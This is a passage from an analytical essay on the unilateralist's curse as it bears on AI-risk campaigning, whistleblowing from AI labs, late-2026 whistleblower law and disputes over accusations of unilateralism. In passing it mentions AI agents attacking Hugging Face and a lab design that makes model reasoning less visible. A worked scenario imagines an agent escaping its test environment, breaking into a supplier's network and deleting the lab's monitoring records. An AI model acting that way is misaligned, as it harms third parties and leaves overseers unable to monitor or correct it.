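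Some officials find the subject off-putting. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, said after the international AI summit in Delhi that discussing very powerful AI in global policy circles is considered impolite and even slightly discrediting. But he attributed this to people hearing "AGI" as an American imperialist idea, which quieter campaigners could not have prevented.

Staying quiet is also a risk, because if the people who worry about extinction say nothing, officials will mostly hear from companies that want fewer rules. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. A network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives reported raising more than $75 million. In Brussels, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials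 held about AI in 2023 were with industry.

Early warnings also help listeners understand a crisis when it comes. Representative Greg Casar of Texas took the risk of extinction seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz reports, so he already had a way to make sense of the Hugging Face attack. In the autumn of 2026, after that attack and Coxon's resignation, Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six dropped in with questions. Apparently for the first time, they asked how much time was left and what they should do. These politicians probably wouldn't have sought out Soares, who co-wrote such a bluntly titled book, if past claims had discredited the campaigners.

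A Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn is similar evidence. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for detailed and alarming forecasts. According to an observer whom Mowshowitz quotes, most of the senators asked good questions, already knew about several incidents, and could explain why using AI to build better AI might make it harder to control. One asked whether they should make it illegal.

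These accounts come from people who wanted Congress to take the risk seriously, and politicians who had dismissed the campaigners wouldn't have visited Soares. We also can't tell how much the campaigns contributed, because the incidents would have alarmed legislators anyway. But members of Congress asked Soares very basic questions more than three years after the first open letters. For these politicians, at least, the problem seems to have been hearing too little about the risk rather than too much.

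## When is whistleblowing or leaking from an AI lab justified?

An employee who has reasonable evidence of a serious danger at an AI lab is usually justified in reporting it confidentially to an authority, even if every colleague has kept quiet, because the unilateralist's curse hardly applies to such a report. Going to the press requires a stronger case. Leaking dangerous technical secrets is almost never justified, because anyone can use them and the curse applies fully.

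### Ellsberg and the imagined vote

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study that showed how hopeless America's military position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues treat the leak as a difficult case for their principle. Many other people had clearance to read the study, and most of them presumably thought that leaking it would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the study secret.

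"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues that a vote on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers could include people who weren't able to leak them. If many of these outsiders would have wanted the papers released, the principle of conformity need not have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them.

Asking what the public would want works fairly well for Ellsberg. The study he leaked described how the government had run a war that citizens paid for and fought in, which gave them a strong claim to a say. But he would have had to guess how people would vote on documents they had never read, and someone who already wants to leak will tend to guess in favour of leaking. The public can also approve leaks that it shouldn't. Most people might vote to see a politician's medical records, for instance, and few could judge whether a page of a weapon design was safe to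 print. The test makes most sense for secrets about how an organisation has behaved and least sense for dangerous techniques.

A simpler answer, suggested by a reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in what the papers revealed, so we can't assume they were thinking only of the common good. If so, Ellsberg had little reason to take their silence as evidence against leaking, and no reason to defer to them because they were the majority.

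### What colleagues' silence shows

People's silence is evidence against disclosure only if they would have spoken up had they thought disclosure would do good. At an AI lab, they may keep quiet because they signed a contract, own valuable shares, feel loyal to their team or fear losing their jobs.

Suppose an employee thinks disclosing a problem is equally likely to do good or harm, and twenty colleagues who know about it have said nothing. If they could speak safely, each might have a 30% chance of disclosing when it would do good and a 10% chance when it would do harm. Their silence should then lower the employee's confidence that disclosure would do good from 50% to under 1%. But if fear reduces those chances to 2% and 1%, the same silence should lower it only to 45%.

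Fear also lowers the chance that at least one of the twenty makes a harmful disclosure, from 88% to 18%. But the chance that anyone makes a good disclosure falls from almost 100% to 33%. A lab in this position doesn't need its staff to be more reluctant to speak.

OpenAI's former exit terms show how a company can keep former employees silent. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned when he left the company in 2024, because he refused to sign a *non-disparagement agreement* that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI for life. The company backed down after press coverage. Outsiders could infer almost nothing about OpenAI's safety from the silence of anyone who had signed the same terms.

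Kokotajlo's refusal to sign didn't reveal any secrets. It kept him free to speak later, so the curse gave him no reason to sign.

That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

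The pressure to stay silent is stronger on some subjects than others. In September 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. When staff can talk like this, their silence about the general danger is somewhat more informative. Their silence about a particular unreleased model is still hard to interpret, because sharing confidential facts can get them fired.

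An employee can get better evidence by privately asking a colleague who already knows about the problem, "Would you report this if nobody could punish you for it?" A colleague who still says no and can explain why is worth listening to. Showing that colleagues are afraid removes only one objection to disclosure, and the employee still needs evidence that something is wrong.

### Reports, press stories and technical leaks

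People often use "whistleblowing" and "leaking" for quite different acts. The table separates them by how much one employee can bring about alone.

| Act | What one employee can cause | Can others undo a mistake? | How far the curse applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting misconduct or danger to an authority | An investigation | Usually, because officials can drop the case | Weakly |
| Telling the press | A public story, if one outlet agrees | Only partly, through a correction or reply | Partly |
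| Leaking a dangerous technical secret | Permanent access for anyone who wants it | No | Fully |

Someone who reports to an authority is in a similar position to Armstrong's malaria researcher, because officials can check the claim before acting on it. Several reports about the same problem may even help, since officials can compare them. Mistaken reports still waste time and can put innocent people under suspicion, but few cause lasting harm to the public.

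Editors also check what they receive, but a source rejected by one newspaper can try another. If each of four outlets has an independent 30% chance of running a story, the chance that at least one will run it is 76%. The curse matters more when the story itself could do damage. A false report that a lab ignored its own safety team may embarrass the company unfairly, but a report that explains how to disable a model's safeguards can hurt people even if it is accurate.

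A technical leak resembles the HIV case because one person is enough to cause it and the effect is the same whoever does it. Copies of Meta's LLaMA weights spread quickly after they leaked. An employee who posted a model's weights to prove that the model was dangerous would give everyone access to it.

#### The firings at OpenAI

These categories can overlap, as they did when OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, traces OpenAI's investigation to a September article about the design of its Astra model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their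 personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had found a further "significant breach of trust" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

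The researchers dispute this. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports Korbak's account that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, the non-profit it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

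Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the breach was. But the dispute shows why it matters which details someone shares. If a lab adopts a design that hides a model's reasoning, other safety researchers have good reason to want to know. They may not need instructions for building it, and those instructions could help rival labs copy the design and make their own models harder to monitor.

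The three researchers fear that the firings have discouraged others at OpenAI from disagreeing openly. If they are right, employees' silence is weaker evidence now than it was in September, whatever the reason for the firings.

### How strong should the evidence be?

The evidence an employee needs depends on how much good a true disclosure would do and how much harm a mistaken one would cause. If *p* is the chance that the accusation is true, disclosure has a positive expected value when

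p > harm if mistaken / (harm if mistaken + gain if true).

If a true report to a regulator would do 5 units of good and a mistaken one would do 1 unit of harm, the employee needs to be only about 17% confident that it is true. If a newspaper story would do the same good when true but 5 units of harm when mistaken, the employee needs to be 50% confident. Since other people could also go to the press, the employee should require somewhat more than 50% to correct for the curse.

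The calculation is different for a dangerous technical secret because releasing it does the same harm whether or not the accusation is true. If releasing a method for making weapons would do 45 units of harm, a leaker's certainty that the company has lied about it doesn't make the release worthwhile.

By the same reasoning, it is usually better to try less drastic channels first. If a regulator is already dealing with the problem, a newspaper story might add only 1 unit of good instead of 5, and the employee would need to be about 83% confident to justify going to the press. If the regulator does nothing, the required confidence returns to 50%. But an employee may have good reason to skip an internal complaint if the managers who would receive it are hiding the problem, or if people could be hurt before anyone answers.

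The employee can also reduce the harm by disclosing less. A journalist may need to know that a lab hid a failed safety test, but not the prompts that made the model fail.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to authorities and employers, which are also the disclosures least subject to the curse. The table shows these laws as of early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Who it covers | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
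| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of the law's safety rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues who can investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | Employers and authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
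| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in the US Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Employers, the Justice Department and Congress |

#### California

*California SB 53* (2025) bars companies that train frontier models from using contracts to stop covered employees making these reports, or punishing them for doing so. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers who aren't accused in them.

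Under the law, a "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who expects a model to injure 30 people might therefore not qualify for protection, unless the company has also broken one of the law's other rules, such as the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Most engineers aren't "covered employees", though California's general whistleblower law still lets them report suspected violations.

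SB 53 makes it easier to prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This matters because motives are hard to establish from outside. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 probably would not have covered her concerns, because a product can be bad for children without posing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

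#### The European Union

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer. It can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate tool for complaints from the general public isn't anonymous.

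According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and has up to three months, or six in exceptional cases, to say what it has done. That may be too slow for an urgent danger. The directive partly allows for this by protecting people who go public when authorities fail to act in time or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

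AIWI, which publishes a guide for AI insiders, says that a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, a German article on the directive, adds that the employer must prove that a later dismissal or pay cut was unrelated to the report. People who hack into a system to get their evidence aren't protected, and independent researchers with no working relationship with the company don't automatically get the employment protections. The strength of protection also varies by country. The European Commission found gaps in how several member states had put the directive into national law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

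#### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its main advantage over SB 53 is that it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger fell well short of a catastrophe and nobody had broken the law. Employees could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

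Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but that it was still pending in November. Unanimous consent is a spoiler case, since any one senator can block it by objecting. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

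Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Two members of the House of Representatives released it in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft's sponsors later split it into several bills and put the safety rules in one called the FRONTIER Act.

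By December one of them, Lori Trahan, was rewriting that bill to override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress replaced SB 53 entirely, employees could lose its protections, including its ban on restrictive contracts, unless the new law contained something similar. If Congress instead set only a minimum standard, California could keep any stronger protections.

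### The leaked Anthropic bill

In autumn 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to people in Washington. According to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, the bill would have let the Commerce Secretary stop a company from training a dangerous model only after convincing a single federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. He says any order would have expired after 45 days, and states could no longer have required companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

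The draft also listed the power to halt a dangerous model among the things states would lose. But that clause wasn't connected to the part of the bill that overrode state law, so as written the states would have kept the power. Wiblin thinks the clause makes sense only if Anthropic meant to take that power away. Readers of leaked drafts often have to work out whether they are looking at a plan or a mistake.

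The leak looks easy to justify. Nobody could build a weapon with the draft, and it concerned a law that would affect everyone. The main cost was that companies and legislators may be less frank with each other in future if they expect their drafts to leak. (The leaker needn't have worked at Anthropic, since other people had the draft too.)

After heavy criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators and make rules about kill switches. By Wiblin's account, it still hadn't agreed to let states halt a model themselves. He partly sympathises with the company's reluctance to give broad powers to a hostile Trump administration, but thinks it would be better to leave power with the states.

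Under outside pressure, AI companies seem readier to change a contract or rewrite a clause than to give up control over their models or staff. Press coverage got OpenAI to back down over Kokotajlo's shares, and criticism won a partial concession from Anthropic. After the three researchers' letter, OpenAI agreed that the industry should commit to keeping models easy to monitor, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But it had already promised in September to let evaluators into the company, and it stood by the firings. Wiblin calls the record of outside pressure "pretty remarkable" for the effort people have put into it, and credits this partly to companies' fear of losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. The cases here support a more modest claim, and because they all became news, we can't infer from them how often pressure fails.

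### An employee finds an undisclosed incident

An engineer at a large AI lab in California is reading old logs when she discovers that an agent escaped from its test environment six weeks ago. It broke into a supplier's network, then deleted records that the lab uses to monitor its agents. She can't find any announcement of the incident. Eleven colleagues have opened the same logs, and none of them has mentioned it.

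She should first find out whether the lab has already reported it. Companies report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the lack of an announcement proves little. Her colleagues' silence also proves little, because each may have assumed someone else had dealt with it. If each of the eleven had an independent 10% chance of raising the alarm, there would be a 31% chance that none did.

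She also needs to know whether the law required a report. The break-in may not be enough, since losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The deleted records matter more, because an incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The lab would then have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the engineer is the first person to understand the logs, the deadline hasn't passed yet.

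A lawyer can tell her whether her job makes her a covered employee or she has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Until she gets that advice, she should write down where the logs are and what they show, but avoid copying them to her own phone, because that would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

An employee can start with the lab's internal channel unless she thinks her managers are hiding the incident. SB 53 requires monthly updates, but a month is too long if the supplier's network is still exposed, so she might ask the lab to show within a week that someone has warned the supplier. If it doesn't, she should go to the state attorney general. The law doesn't require her to complain internally first, so she can start there if she expects someone to destroy the logs.

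A whistleblower's report should cover what the AI agent did, when it happened and who knew. She can be wrong about some of this and still have acted reasonably, because investigators can examine the logs themselves.

Going to a journalist would be harder to justify, and SB 53 wouldn't protect her. It might still be right if officials did nothing and the supplier remained in danger, though she could warn the supplier directly first. If she spoke to a journalist, she could reveal the break-in and that the lab kept it from the supplier. She should leave out how the agent escaped, because those details could help someone repeat the attack.

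But suppose the incident team shows her that the lab warned the supplier the next day and reported the deleted records to the state within the deadline. A leak would then protect hardly anyone. She may still believe that labs should have to tell the public about such incidents, and she can argue for that without revealing this one.

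## Is the argument used to silence dissent?

People have sometimes called others "unilateralist" in ways that could discourage them from acting or speaking, but few cases are documented, and none shows that the label alone silenced anyone.

The charge is that calling an action unilateralist can stop it without anyone having to argue that it is harmful. This is most plausible in a small field with few funders, as AI safety was for much of its history. Someone with a reputation for acting alone may struggle to win a grant or a job there, and may never learn what they supposedly did wrong. If one accusation is enough to stop people, everyone who can make it has a veto, and vetoes block good initiatives too often.

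### Do people already conform too much?

According to *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something. The essay's main objection is that people already conform too much, so a principle of conformity would be "just one more source of drag on progress". It mentions the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which many people gave a plainly wrong answer about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had given it.

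Freitas-Groff's *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that instinct may already lead people to conform as much as the principle recommends, in which case adding deliberate caution would make them conform too much. He accepts that the right amount of conformity is hard to know.

But a harmful action needs only one person who doesn't conform. Telling everyone to conform more won't help if that person ignores the advice, and it may make the others even slower to speak up for a good idea.

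### When a majority counts as one opinion

A reader of the essay points out that a majority can hold fewer independent opinions than a minority. Suppose 90% of a population follows one religion and gets its opinion on some topic from the same teacher, "Guru Z". The other 10% follow many different teachers, all of whom think Guru Z is wrong. Someone who counts people instead of independent opinions will call any action that Guru Z opposes unilateral.

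Suppose ten people oppose an action because the same expert told them it was harmful, while three others independently conclude that it would do good. If the expert and the three are each right 70% of the time, and the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, there is an 84% chance that it is good. Someone who mistook the ten for independent judges would put the chance below 1%.

The same reader mentions a technique that the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls *extremising*. When forecasters who don't usually think alike reach the same conclusion, it makes sense to be more confident than any of them. If five people each start by giving something a 50% chance, and separate evidence moves each of them to 70%, the chance given all their evidence is about 99%. If they all relied on the same evidence, it is still 70%.

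A group can get this benefit only if its members feel free to conclude that the group is wrong. The reader worries that people who fear unilateral action will discourage this, and suggests the slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

### The argument over EA Funds

One documented use of the curse was to defend having fewer funders. In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism launched EA Funds, which let donors leave the choice of grants to expert managers. *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) reports that the four funds had soon raised $672,925. Most of the managers had ties to Open Philanthropy. One of them, Nick Beckstead, described himself as "a natural first funder" for new projects on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe).

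A commenter who raised money for projects liked having one place to apply, but worried that there would be nobody else to ask if the managers wrongly rejected a project. The funds' organiser replied that centralisation helps against the unilateralist's curse, because a bad project is more likely to find a backer when there are more funders. The organiser also shared this worry, and wanted room for people with different worldviews.

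Both concerns follow from the naive model, in which a lone funder backs fewer bad projects than five independent funders would, but also rejects more good ones.

Others in the discussion proposed vetoes, though these were ideas for debate and nobody had imposed them. One was to put several people with different worldviews in charge of each fund and give each person three vetoes a year. Another was a league of donors who could collectively block each other's donations, perhaps with a cash deposit to discourage members from leaving whenever they wanted to make an unpopular gift.

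One participant denied that the curse applied to donations. They argued that many donors can each give a project a different amount, so a gift isn't a single act that one person carries out on everyone's behalf. Another replied with an example in which one charity does 1 unit of good per dollar and everyone can judge it correctly, while 100 others do only 0.1 units but are hard to judge. If a donor's estimates for the hard cases are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the 100 will look better than the first charity. This is a real problem, but it isn't the unilateralist's curse, because the only donor in the world would face it too. Pooling estimates would reduce the problem, but a veto could block the donor's better choices.

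In this case people used the argument openly, and others answered it on its merits. The concentration of money was a more lasting problem. *EA Funds organisational update* reports that the funds, by then separate from the Centre for Effective Altruism, moved over $35 million in a year. Open Philanthropy paid for all of the funds' operations and a substantial share of two funds' budgets. An applicant rejected by Open Philanthropy could still apply to EA Funds, but the people there depended on Open Philanthropy's money.

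### Conjecture's campaigning

The label was used more directly against Conjecture, a London AI safety company co-founded in 2021 by Connor Leahy, the former student who had copied GPT-2. In June 2023 an anonymous group called Omega published a long critique of the company's research, leadership and contacts with politicians and journalists. Omega thought there was a reasonable risk that this outreach was alarmist and might "decrease the credibility of x-risk" (existential risk).

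When readers questioned this, Omega explained that building such relationships is unilateralist "when it can decrease goodwill amongst policymakers". This definition is much looser than the one in the 2016 article. Almost any campaign, even one that does far more good than harm, can annoy some policymaker. The looser definition also leaves out whether one group's mistake could decide the outcome for everyone, and whether other groups had considered the same outreach and rejected it.

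The critics warned that policymakers might become less willing to listen to anyone else. They said they had heard reports of this happening, but readers couldn't check because the sources wanted confidentiality. Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and said they couldn't answer it properly without the missing details. They suspected that the complaint about unilateral action really came from a disagreement over strategy. Conjecture had criticised effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it wanted a ban on building superintelligence.

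The critics denied this. They said that many people in the same community made similar complaints about the labs, and that they agreed with some of those complaints. They also published Conjecture's reply in full and changed parts of the critique in response. The use of the label is documented, but the damage to policymakers' goodwill and the motive Conjecture suspected are allegations.

### Cremer and Kemp's paper

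Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described stronger pressure, but nothing in their account shows that anyone called them unilateralist. Their 2021 paper criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology, and argued for more democracy in the field. They published the 28th version, and said that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of whom they had sought out as likely sceptics.

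According to Cremer and Kemp, some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. The two said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute, and that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

The paper and the public complaint are documented, but outsiders know about the private conversations mainly from one side's summary, and the people accused remain unnamed. One defender understood the warnings as colleagues looking out for the pair rather than passing on a threat from a funder. Another noted that Open Philanthropy had regularly funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the pair worked. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, said it pained him to hear what had happened and offered to fund or otherwise support serious criticism of the movement's ideas.

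Even a mistaken fear of losing funding can keep people quiet. Cremer and Kemp said that many effective altruists had privately thanked them for saying things they wouldn't dare to write themselves. Their account suggests that some people in the field were afraid to oppose its funders, which would make an accusation of unilateralism more powerful. In a related complaint, they asked the movement to stop treating everything as an information hazard.

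People who abandon a criticism rarely make that public, so there could be many more cases than are on record, and it is impossible to say how common they are.

### Who gets called a unilateralist?

Critics complain that people apply the label "unilateralist" to small campaign groups but not to powerful funders or companies training frontier models. One critic of effective altruism felt he was expected to "build consensus" before trying anything risky, while Open Philanthropy could give OpenAI $30 million.

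In a later online discussion, one participant said that people at the centre of the movement had called groups that criticised the labs "unilateralist", "not serious" and "untrustworthy". The participant accepted that some of these doubts were genuine, but thought people amplified them when a group was openly critical. The participant added that many people hoped to work at a lab one day, which gave them a reason not to criticise one. Another participant, who ran a website assessing the labs' safety practices, replied that most criticism of Conjecture's campaigning was legitimate, and that senior safety researchers had responded very favourably to the website.

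Scott Alexander wrote in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that people worried about AI, besides failing to fight AI companies, "keep creating them and leading investment in them". During the argument about Conjecture, one commenter called the movement's support for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the worst example of the unilateralist's curse.

There is some evidence against a simple double standard. Omega planned to review Anthropic after Conjecture, and the labs have plenty of critics, who more often accuse them of racing or recklessness than of unilateralism. Nobody seems to have counted how often each kind of organisation is called unilateralist, so a few examples on either side can't show how unevenly the label is used.

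Part of the unevenness comes from the theory itself, because other people's restraint is evidence against an action only if they could have taken it. Many people could start a campaign group, but very few could pay for a frontier model. Someone who applies the argument correctly may therefore use it more often against people with small budgets.

The curse is a poor guide to who most needs restraining. Suppose a small campaign has a 50% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and training a new frontier model has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units. The expected harm from the model is 100 times greater, even if only one company could build it. Powerful organisations need outside checks because their mistakes do so much harm, whether or not the curse applies to them.

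### What the principle asks people to give up

The principle of conformity limits people's actions rather than their beliefs, so it does not justify telling a colleague to stop doubting the group or arguing with it.

This distinction is less helpful for campaigners, because their work is speaking. It is more useful to ask whether other people can correct the speaker's mistake. If Conjecture tells a minister something false, another group can ask for a meeting and explain why it is wrong, though the minister may not agree to see them. But if someone publishes a working recipe for a weapon, no reply can make readers forget it. A reader of the "mostly good" essay similarly argues that the printing press gave authors little power to act alone, because a text achieves nothing until an audience accepts it. The curse is therefore a strong argument against publishing the recipe, but a very weak one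 against criticising a funder or a company.

When a mistake would be permanent, it can be reasonable to ask someone to wait even without proof that the action is harmful. But people can imagine a disaster to support either acting or waiting. In a discussion on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, one participant agreed that public campaigning has risks, but objected that there is an equally strong story against avoiding it, in which safety researchers make steady technical progress and still fail.

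A rule is harder to misuse if people agree on it before they know whose project it will stop. The biologists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 had to stop their own experiments too. A similar rule for AI might require an outside review before any action that others couldn't undo. It would apply to a lab that wanted to publish a powerful model's weights, but not to most speeches and open letters.

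### How to tell a fair use from an abusive one

Four questions can help someone judge whether an accusation of unilateralism deserves attention.

1. Has the objector said what harm they expect? Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmful, and someone calls 80% of the harmful ones unilateralist but also 60% of the good ones. The label then raises the chance that an action is harmful only from 50% to 57%. If they objected to just 10% of good actions, it would raise the chance to 89%. An objector who has to describe the harm will find it harder to object to everything.

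2. Are the objectors independent? They may all have heard the same rumour or depend on the same funder. Formal links can mislead in either direction, though. The writer of *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* was alarmed to find several effective altruist organisations under one board and assumed that its purpose was central control. The writer later decided that the aim was to share operations and oversight, but still thought the organisations had too little protection from interference.

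3. Would the same rule bind the objector? A funder who wants campaigners to consult widely should be willing to consult widely before making a risky grant. If the funder claims an exception, it should be one that a campaigner in the same position could also use.

4. Is there a way to appeal? The person accused should be able to see the reasons, answer them and ask someone else to decide. When the evidence is confidential, a person both sides trust could examine it. An objection should also have an end date, or "not yet" can become a permanent refusal.

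Suppose a campaign group with three staff plans newspaper adverts about a lab's safety record. The head of a much larger organisation calls the plan unilateralist and asks the group to stop. The group should ask what would go wrong. The head might explain that a senator is likely to withdraw support for a safety bill if the adverts appear before next month's vote. That would be a good reason to consider waiting until after the vote.

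The group should still ask the other organisations that object whether they heard this from the senator's office or only from the head, and find out whether the larger organisation holds back its own adverts before important votes. If the two sides can't agree, they could ask someone with no stake in either organisation to hear them both within a week. But a head who can't describe any harm and won't let anyone else judge the matter has given the group no reason to cancel the adverts.
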